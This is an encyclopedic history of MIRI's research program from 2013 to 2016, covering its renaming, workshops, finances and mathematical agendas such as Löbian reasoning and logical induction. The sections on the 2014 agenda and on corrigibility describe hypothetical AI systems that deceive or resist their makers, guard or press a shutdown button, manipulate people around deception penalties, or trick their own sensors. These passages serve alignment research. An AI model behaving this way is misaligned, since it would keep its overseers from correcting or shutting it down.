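# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013 to 2016: public face and research program

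## How the institute described and ran itself after the renaming

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its mission is to ensure that the creation of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people turns out well for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and worked there alone until 2004. By 2006, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort went into outreach, which came to include a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit and the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. The institute called its research area "Friendly AI", meaning a self-improving AI that stably keeps humane values. Stability is the hard part because a program that rewrites its own code might lose the goals its makers gave it.

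In early 2013 the institute took its present name, cut back its outreach and made mathematics its main work. Nearly everything on record about how it carried out that change comes from its own blog posts, yearly reviews and lists of events. Those documents are good evidence of what its leaders intended, and fair evidence of events that outsiders also attended. They prove little about the worth of the research, because the researchers were judging their own work.

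### The new name

The immediate cause of the renaming was the sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012. The institute agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organisations, and it announced the new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013. The name reveals little to a stranger, which MIRI considered an advantage. In its market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for a place whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as precedents. Its mission stayed the same, but research was now its only remaining activity, as rationality training had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

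A redesigned website, intelligence.org, followed in February. In *Welcome to Intelligence.org*, MIRI tied the design to its move from "movement-building" to technical research. The home page prominently featured its research and research advisers. Separate pages invited applications from volunteers, interns, visiting fellows and research fellows, while recordings of the old Summit talks went under the About page. From March to the end of 2013 the site averaged 28,613 visitors a month, about double the traffic of the old address. A list of recommended courses for would-be researchers drew more views than the donation page, even though every page of the site linked to the donation page. This is a better sign of interest from mathematicians than the total number of visitors.

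### The strategy of April 2013

In April MIRI published *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, a short post that explained its decisions to do less outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI doubted that more outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also begun to do outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

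Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, later wrote in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute had provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when it entered talks to sell the Summit. He added that MIRI would have kept running the Summit if the sale had failed. Much of the decision therefore came before the early 2013 planning that the April post describes.

The institute also continued its outreach. Yudkowsky stayed on salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction about clear thinking, and the institute gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of its opening. When someone new gave money or did useful research, Muehlhauser would ask how they had first heard of the institute, and the most common answer was this story. There was no specific evidence that talks on the dangers of AI at universities and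 technology companies had been valuable. He planned to do less of this direct outreach in 2014 and more indirect outreach.

MIRI had previously produced exposition and strategic research as well as mathematics, and it divided Friendly AI research into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". It chose to focus on mathematics partly because more exposition seemed unnecessary, with a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on the way. Strategic research, on how AI will develop and what might be done about it, still seemed valuable, but few people could do it well and much of the earlier analysis had never been written down. The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were those nobody could yet state precisely, and good work on them was equally hard to buy.

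Some mathematical problems were already available to work on. MIRI gave the example of the Löbian obstacle. Because of theorems by Gödel and Löb, an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky had worked on such questions for years, which gave the institute an advantage in this area. MIRI also hoped that the philosophy would eventually become mathematics, as it had when Shannon formalized information and Kolmogorov formalized complexity.

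MIRI's remaining argument was that mathematical work could attract academic attention more easily than strategic work. Strategic work rests on assumptions that other scholars may reject, whereas a mathematician can enjoy a well-defined problem without holding any view about AI. MIRI gave one example, a draft result that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had seen and commented on within hours of MIRI posting it.

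The 2013 self-review gives this argument fairly weak support. Muehlhauser reported that the strong researchers he approached complained most often that the work was "not formal enough", or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend. The workshops and problem descriptions had reached many new people but led to less independent work than he had hoped. Mathematicians could be given the problems without any mention of AI, but he saw a risk that people who treated them as ordinary mathematics might spend their time on neighbouring questions of no use to the institute. Gowers's comment shows that a result can attract a famous mathematician's attention, but it doesn't show that outsiders will do the work.

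The claim was only that mathematics would win attention more easily than strategy or philosophy. The complaints do not refute this, because Muehlhauser did not measure how strategy papers fared in the same year. Some of the complaints were also about the writing, which an author can fix.

### The workshops

The new plan relied mainly on small workshops, which MIRI expected to cost only about $5,000 each. MIRI preferred them to hiring because it did not yet know how to produce this kind of research efficiently and wanted to test cheap variations. The model was a week-long meeting in November 2012, at which MIRI brought together Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who developed a new probabilistic logic. Most later meetings covered decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, or logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from one's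 existing knowledge when one has not had time to work it out.

| Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Logic and probability | 4 |
| April 2013 (three weeks) | Several open problems at once | 12 |
| July 2013 | Logical uncertainty and self-reference | 8 |
| September 2013 | Decision theory | 11 |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | Logical uncertainty and self-reference | 11 |
| December 2013 | Logical uncertainty and self-reference | 13 |
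| May 2014 | Various problems, veterans only | 9 |
| May to August 2015 | Six introductory workshops | 9 to 11 each |
| April 2016 | Type theory and formal verification | 8 |
| May and June 2016 | Four colloquium workshops | 14 to 20 each |
| August 2016 | Decision theory, veterans only | 9 |
| August, October and December 2016 | Machine learning and AI safety | 11, 8 and 10 |
| November 2016 | The 2014 research agenda, mostly veterans | 13 |

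Most of these figures come from the lists of names on MIRI's *Research Workshops* page, copies of which differ. Another copy mistakenly gives the April 2013 meeting the July meeting's number and eight participants. The better copy lists twelve people for April, which fits both the self-review and MIRI's previously announced plan to invite the four from November and eight more. It yields 35 different people for 2013, exactly Muehlhauser's total, while the faulty copy yields 33, leaving out Jessica Taylor, who later led the institute's second research agenda, and one other person. However, only the faulty copy has attendance figures for the 2016 colloquium. Because staff can alter a live page years after the event, a dated post or a dated capture in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is more reliable evidence of what the institute published at the time.

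The 35 people of 2013 were a junior group. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and three were assistant professors or above. Almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those came to a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with the institute.

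The workshops were a good way to find staff. MIRI hired six research fellows between April 2014 and December 2015, and according to the participant lists, all six had first attended a workshop. Nate Soares moved from workshop to staff the fastest. He was working at Google when he found the recommended courses, studied several of the textbooks, and attended the December 2013 workshop. He recalled in *Introductions* that he received a job offer soon after. He joined in April 2014, together with Benya Fallenstein, and wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as lead author.

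Scott Garrabrant attended the first of the 2015 workshops, on decision theory, in May of that year while at the University of California, Los Angeles, and became a full-time fellow in December. Nine months later he was the lead author of the Logical Induction paper. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) attributes job offers for Garrabrant and Bárász directly to the summer 2015 events. Both already had ties to MIRI. Bárász had been one of the four in November 2012, and a footnote in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) names Garrabrant among that year's visiting researchers. The workshops seem to have let MIRI and the two researchers assess each other over a long period.

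The institute held only one workshop in 2014, which left staff more time to write and recruit. In the summer of 2015 it held six, in a deliberate effort to involve more people. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself without predicting each of its actions. Four people from the institute attended all six, and each workshop had five to seven other participants.

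MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI in May and June 2016. More than fifty researchers took part, and the speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tom Dietterich, a leading figure in machine learning. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) describes the series as "month-long", but the workshops ran from 28 May to 17 June, and the previous review had given the length as three weeks.

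### A new director, more staff and more money

Muehlhauser left on 1 June 2015 for a research post at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. He wrote in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that the whole board supported Soares as his successor. Soares said that growing the research team was one of his top priorities. Answering questions online on 11 June, he added "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He said that journals had rejected several of the institute's papers over their "weird AI motivation", and that he expected this to happen less in future.

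When asked how the institute measured its success, Soares listed papers, papers at prestigious conferences, workshop attendance, the size of the team and the number of outsiders who had produced a technical result. He also listed progress on the core problems, but called it "a very fuzzy metric". Most of the countable items measure activity, so an institute can do well on them while working on the wrong problems.

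At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by saying that administrators were easier to find than researchers and spared the researchers from fundraising and organising events. The institute had three researchers at the end of 2014 and six a year later, even though Soares had moved from research to management. In mid-2015 it set a goal of roughly ten researchers. By March 2017 it had seven, and had put off hiring a specialist in type theory for at least six months.

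Readers can check the institute's finances against its tax filings, which the institute also prepared, but for the tax authority. The figures below come from the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page on the site of ProPublica, a news organisation that republishes the filings.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Wages, excluding executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $188,729 |
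| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $80,257 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $253,532 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 | $430,777 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $641,934 |

Spending fell by almost half in the year of the renaming. Income from services fell from $295,086 to $1,203 after the institute sold its conference. Wages outside the executive group then rose eightfold in three years. The contribution totals in the institute's own reviews differ from the filings by one dollar for 2014, five dollars for 2015 and about $7,500 for 2016, so its accounts of its income can be trusted. *MIRI’s 2015 winter fundraiser* set out a plan to spend $1,825,000 in 2016, and the institute came close to that.

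A few large gifts mattered a great deal. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer, gave over $500,000 in 2013, which let the research programme grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned. In 2016 the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson gave $300,000, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research.

### The machine learning agenda

In May 2016 the institute turned part of its effort towards machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. MIRI (2016) announced in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. The other half would stay with the 2014 agenda, which made no assumption about what advanced AI would be like. Taylor's group would study the narrower case in which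 techniques similar to those of 2016 were enough to produce AI with general intelligence. It would look mainly at systems that carry out limited tasks rather than ones that try to improve the world at large.

The programme had eight problems. The first was to make a classifier recognise when its training does not settle a case, and ask for clarification. For example, if every tank in its training photographs was under cloud and every other scene was sunny, it should ask about a tank in sunshine. The second was to train a system to imitate people safely. The third was to get a system to report what a person needs to know to assess its work, such as whether a story it has produced is plagiarised. The fourth was to make a system produce new examples of a concept that are not extreme cases. A system that has studied a hundred burritos should not make tiny ones because they are cheaper. The fifth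 was to define goals by the state of the world instead of sensor readings, since a system could satisfy a goal based on readings by tricking its own sensors.

The other three are about restraint. Researchers would look for a general measure of side effects, so that a machine told to build a house does not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. As a further safeguard, they wanted systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. They also wanted to remove the incentives that nearly any goal creates, such as the incentive to gather resources or prevent one's own shutdown.

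*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out the full programme that July. It placed the programme between the 2014 agenda, which gave much of its space to a general theory of reliable reasoning, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, which stayed closer to existing systems. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI again promised to spend about half its time on the programme.

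Taylor also had a practical reason for the change. She wrote that such work has "more obvious connections to the leading paradigms in AI" than logical uncertainty has, and so is better suited to collaboration with AI researchers. This is in tension with the institute's argument of April 2013. It had chosen mathematics partly because it could attract academics, and three years later it was turning to machine learning for the same reason. The first workshop on the new agenda, in August 2016, brought eight people from outside the institute, the October workshop brought three, and the December workshop brought five.

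The agenda concentrated on two areas: error tolerance, or keeping a system safe when its makers have got something wrong, and value specification, or giving it the right goals. Soares had predicted modest progress in both for 2016. MIRI later graded progress in the first as "limited" and in the second as "weak-to-modest", which it attributed partly to how new the work was and partly to time spent writing papers. It gave much better grades to its work on logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. MIRI's willingness to record a miss makes the grades more credible, but MIRI (2016) did not publish the predictions until August of that year, and nobody outside the institute took part in the grading.

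### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The institute's vocabulary changed over the same years. In 2013 it still used "Friendly AI" in its strategy and its review of the year. In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, a post that cites Bostrom's 2014 book, Muehlhauser worried that the term suggested an attempt to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". He thought "high-assurance" promised more than anyone would believe, "control" might provoke objections about the rights of machines, and "ethical" sounded too philosophical. He settled, without enthusiasm, on "AGI safety", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In the discussion below the post, he explained that the institute most needed to attract brilliant researchers and that a home-made term put them off.

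The institute replaced the term "Friendly AI research" with "AI alignment research". Its December 2014 agenda was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and a system is "aligned" in this sense if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. When asked about the change in June 2015, Soares said that the institute had consulted Stuart Russell and that, as far as he remembered, Russell had suggested the term. The research problems carried over under the new name. For example, the Löbian obstacle, the model "math problem" of April 2013, was still on the list in the 2015 review, under the heading of Vingean reflection.

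Later documents use the new terms for earlier years. In August 2016 Soares wrote that technical progress on "AI alignment" had been the institute's primary goal since 2013, though in its strategy that year the institute called the goal Friendly AI. MIRI also retitled its 2014 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explaining that the new title was meant to show that the paper takes one of several approaches to alignment, another being Taylor's. Taylor and her co-authors cite it under the new title with the old date, so the name "Agent Foundations" can look older than it is.

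## The 2014 research agenda and the mathematics behind it

Readers who distrust the institute's assessments of itself can still check its theorems. But a correct proof does not show that the problem it solves matters for any machine people will build. The institute argued that its problems do matter in Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, released on 23 December 2014.

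### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system (one smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) would by default have a reason to take resources that people now use, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it. Its makers face three challenges: getting the system to reliably pursue the goals they give it, choosing goals that are good for people, and, since early versions will contain mistakes, getting the system to help its programmers correct them.

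Testing alone will not meet these challenges, they argue. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this result. A more intelligent search could find even stranger solutions, so people need to understand why a system will behave well outside the test. The example supports the warning better than the proposed remedy, because it is hard to see what theory of oscillators would have alerted the experimenters to the signals from nearby computers.

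The understanding the agenda calls for combines an exact statement of the problem the system should solve with an explanation of why that particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone builds the system, but work on the statement can begin at once and takes up most of the agenda.

Soares and Fallenstein want theoretical foundations for general intelligence like those that exist for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because chess moves do not follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work back from the finished games to the best move. No computer can search the whole tree, but the solution gave programmers the ideas they needed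 to design and judge usable programs. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice has often come before theory, but claim that theory must come first where mistakes can kill people.

An early reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before capable machines existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. The reader also said that even a primitive prototype helps greatly in thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would help, but none existed, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety until one did. Other critics pointed out that engineers building bridges and aircraft knew the basic physical laws and still had to experiment. Soares accepted this, but thought existing systems were too far from general intelligence for experiments on them to have a good chance of staying relevant.

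The deeper disagreement was over whether general intelligence has an ideal form. Critics saw the human mind, the only known example, as a collection of learned rules of thumb that doesn't approximate any ideal. Soares replied that anyone who knows how to build intelligence with limited computing power should be able to describe how to build it with unlimited power, which is an easier problem, and that nobody could yet do this reliably. This is a good answer to people who think the problem is already understood, but it doesn't show that builders need the ideal solution first, since evolution produced human minds without one. Soares allowed that piling up rules of thumb might work, but feared that the result would more likely be unsafe. The chess analogy is therefore an argument about how to make AI trustworthy, and doesn't offer much guidance on how people will make it capable.

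### How they chose the problems

Soares and Fallenstein set four conditions for including a problem. It had to be concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to have few people working on it already, which ruled out program verification (proving that software meets its specification) despite its importance. It had to help with alignment in particular, and it had to be work that people could not safely leave to early AI systems. Computer vision fails this last condition, because nearly any capable system would have reasons to improve its own sight. Preventing deception meets it, because a machine with an incentive to deceive could not be trusted with that problem.

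The condition about alignment is the hardest for the agenda to meet. Soares and Fallenstein report that some people thought the agenda read like general AI theory, and they concede that progress on it could make intelligent systems of any kind easier to design. They answer that people might create a superintelligence with poorly understood methods but are unlikely to align one that way, so better theory helps more with alignment.

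### The six topics

Four of the six topics concern the reliable pursuit of goals. One of them, realistic world models, is about how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that stands outside its world. It receives one bit at a time, considers every environment that a computer could generate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Marcus Hutter later extended the idea to AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts and collects rewards. A real machine is part of its environment, and nobody had worked out which environments such a machine should consider possible or how to weigh them.

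Goals raise a further difficulty. Like Taylor's group later, Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to score the state of the world instead of the agent's observations, for example by how much diamond the world contains. But if a programmer defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms and the agent's best model of the world uses quantum physics, the agent has to find the diamond in a model whose basic parts don't include atoms.

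Decision theory concerns how an agent should work out what would happen if it did something that it will not do. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so every other action it considers is impossible. This causes a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a program plays against a perfect copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the copy must make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should count as a copy, since the other program might be written in a different language or behave the same way only 98 per cent of the time.

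The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a box that has one chute at the top, two at the bottom and a complex machine inside. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But someone who knows exactly which machine it is may still be unable to work out which chute a ball will come out of. The theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what it knows. The question is what probabilities a limited reasoner should give to logical sentences. Hutter and others had defined an attractive starting point, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. The institute published its own proposal in September 2016.

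Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can judge a more intelligent successor. The agent could not work out all of the successor's actions in advance unless it were already as intelligent.

The fifth topic is error tolerance, and its main problem is corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, because the agent will achieve less of that goal once someone changes it. Penalties for deception are a weak remedy, as the agent would look for kinds of manipulation that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein reduce the difficulty to a toy case, the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button or prevent others from pressing it.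 If the agent expects to achieve more by running, it will guard the button, but if its designers make shutdown worth more, it will press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" is meant to balance the two values exactly, but Soares and Fallenstein consider it only a partial solution.

Value learning, the last topic, concerns how a system can acquire good goals. A machine told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects. More intelligence would not fix this, because a system can understand a purpose without sharing it, just as people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not give up contraception. No one can write out human intentions in full, so the system has to learn them from examples. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest lesson may be to build easily made puppets that mimic happiness.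 The system therefore has to notice what its examples leave unclear and ask about it.

### The Löbian obstacle

The institute studied successors mainly through a simplified model in which agents rely on formal proofs. In the abstract of their report on the subject, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defend proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

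Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let □φ stand for "there is a proof of φ in T". Löb's theorem, in the form that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves. When φ is a contradiction, this statement amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

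Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can prove that if the successor takes some action b, there is a proof in T that b is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs more than the existence of that proof. It needs to conclude that b is in fact safe.
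3. The natural way to get there is to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only where it already proves that b is safe.

The Löbian obstacle is that the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which it cannot do if the successor is more intelligent than itself.

An obvious repair is to give the successor a weaker system. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. For suitably simple safety claims, an agent using PA+10 can approve a successor using PA+9, but after ten such steps the successor has only PA. Fallenstein found an infinite descending sequence of sound systems, each of which proves the next consistent. MIRI described it in one of seven short reports released from the December 2013 workshop.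 A line of agents using these systems never has to end, though each successor still lacks something its parent could prove. *A simple model of the loebstacle* keeps the same system for every agent, and there too the agents at first fail to trust their successors.

Trusting a successor's proofs too much is also a problem, as Fallenstein and Soares showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). In their example, an agent must press a button but can do so on any day. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts any such proof, it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox.

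Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) took the work closer to real software by using HOL, a logic used by proof-checking programs. They built a principle connecting HOL to a model of itself. HOL cannot prove itself consistent, so they had to assume the existence of a sufficiently large type, roughly a very large collection of objects. They tried to make this assumption match one that set theorists study, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

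These partial solutions require either successors that grow weaker or an assumption from outside the system. None gives an agent unlimited trust in an equal without one of these compromises. How much that matters depends on the kind of system. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a later appeal for help with this line of work, thought the problem important for a system that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, the commenter preferred designs with a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, where proofs of good behaviour might be easier.

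### Probability in place of truth

Alfred Tarski had proved a related limit, that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false". Christiano and his three colleagues designed the probabilistic logic of the November 2012 workshop to avoid this limit, and published it as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They gave the language a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. They then proved that probabilities can be assigned consistently so that, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the statement that it does has probability 1.

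If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than one half", its probability must be exactly one half. If the probability were below one half, the rule would give probability 1 to the statement that it is below one half. That statement is equivalent to G, so G would have probability 1, a contradiction. If the probability were above one half, the same reasoning would give G probability 0, also a contradiction. The paradox disappears because the language never assigns probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is exactly one half.

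The proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no practical way to compute one. The move to probability also did not remove the problem with successors. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the obstacles due to Gödel carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

### Robust cooperation

Löb's theorem turned out to be useful at the April 2013 workshop. The resulting paper concerns a prisoner's dilemma that two programs play once, after reading each other's source code. LaVictoire announced the preprint in a post, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and listed the paper there as one of the workshop's three projects.

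Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two versions with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other. If two programs each simulate their opponent, they simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

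Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol □ now means provability in PA.

1. The second program cooperates if there is a proof of A, so PA proves □A → B.
2. The first cooperates if there is a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A.
3. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
4. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
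5. Lines 3 and 4 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. Because each program acts on a proof of cooperation, they do not end up in mutual defection, which at first looks equally consistent. The programs' own rules supply the implication □φ → φ, which the cautious parent in the previous example needed but could not get.

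If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in PA+1 because FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

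No program is best against all opponents, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "In a word, no, not yet." Real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. Barasz and colleagues proved that such cooperation is possible, but they did not claim that it is practical.

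Other researchers continued this work. According to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the paper appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop, and Critch published a form of Löb's theorem for limited resources in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoided the endless simulation with a different kind of program, which sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) again derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem. This partly supports the institute's hope in 2013 that well-defined problems would attract researchers, although Critch was on its staff and the interest was mostly in game theory.

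### Publication and later versions

MIRI supported the agenda with six papers, one on each topic, and listed them in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. It released the overview in time for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's conference on the future of AI, held in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. In July 2016 MIRI announced that the overview, under its new "Agent Foundations" title, would be a chapter in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, due in 2017.

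Soares and Fallenstein changed the text as well as the title in the later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The conditions for choosing problems come near the front. The opening makes superhuman AI depend on continued progress, whereas the 2014 opening treated it as clearly on its way "barring catastrophe". In 2014 they called it crucial "that the theory come first", but in the revision they require only "certain theoretical insights". The later version also has no section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?". In the 2014 section with that heading, they answered that starting early was wiser than attempting all the relevant theory at the last minute.

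## Logical induction, the paper of September 2016

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. This rule causes trouble in mathematics, because in logic a mathematical truth follows from any statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace awareness of this problem to at least I. J. Good in 1950.

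Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it obeys all such rules. A coherent assignment can represent uncertainty about sentences that the axioms leave open. But Yuan (2016) explained in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that it gives probability 1 to everything provable, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a digit of π.

It is hard to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before a proof is found, as mathematicians do when they call a conjecture likely. Getting theorems right eventually is easy, because a program could give every sentence probability 0 and raise it to 1 when it finds a proof.

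### The two papers of April 2016

The institute's researchers had solved parts of the problem earlier that year. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relations between claims. They looked for conditions that a reasoner could meet at every stage of its thinking and that would lead to coherence in the end. They settled on three:

- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
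- If a program can efficiently list sentences that each provably imply the next, the probability given to the nth sentence on day n settles down to a limit.
- If a program can efficiently list triples of sentences, exactly one of which is provably true in each triple, the three probabilities for the nth triple on day n come to sum to 1.

The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, dealt with statistical patterns. A reasoner who can't compute a remote digit of π should give each possible value a probability of about 10%. Learning to make such forecasts is difficult when the answers may arrive long afterward. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every claim in a block is true if some remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but a forecaster who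 said 50% each time has a terrible record after a block of a billion true claims. The remedy is to judge forecasts only on claims far enough apart that the answer to one is available before the next.

In MIRI's announcement of the September paper, Soares wrote that neither aim had been very difficult to achieve alone. But the researchers were surprised to find that their simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with their simple algorithms for the other. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to achieve both at once.

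### The criterion

The September paper treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. The reasoner posts a price for every sentence each day and must buy or sell at that price. The definition has four further parts:

- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
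- A *trader* is a program that produces a rule each day for buying and selling at the posted prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.
- A *plausible world* on a given day is a way of marking every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the process has published so far.
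- A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed loss but rises without limit.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes exactly $1 and keeps a risk-free 20 cents. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat the sale every day and make unbounded profits. If both prices were 40 cents, the trader would instead buy both shares for 80 cents, and together they would be worth $1. In a logical inductor, the sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1.

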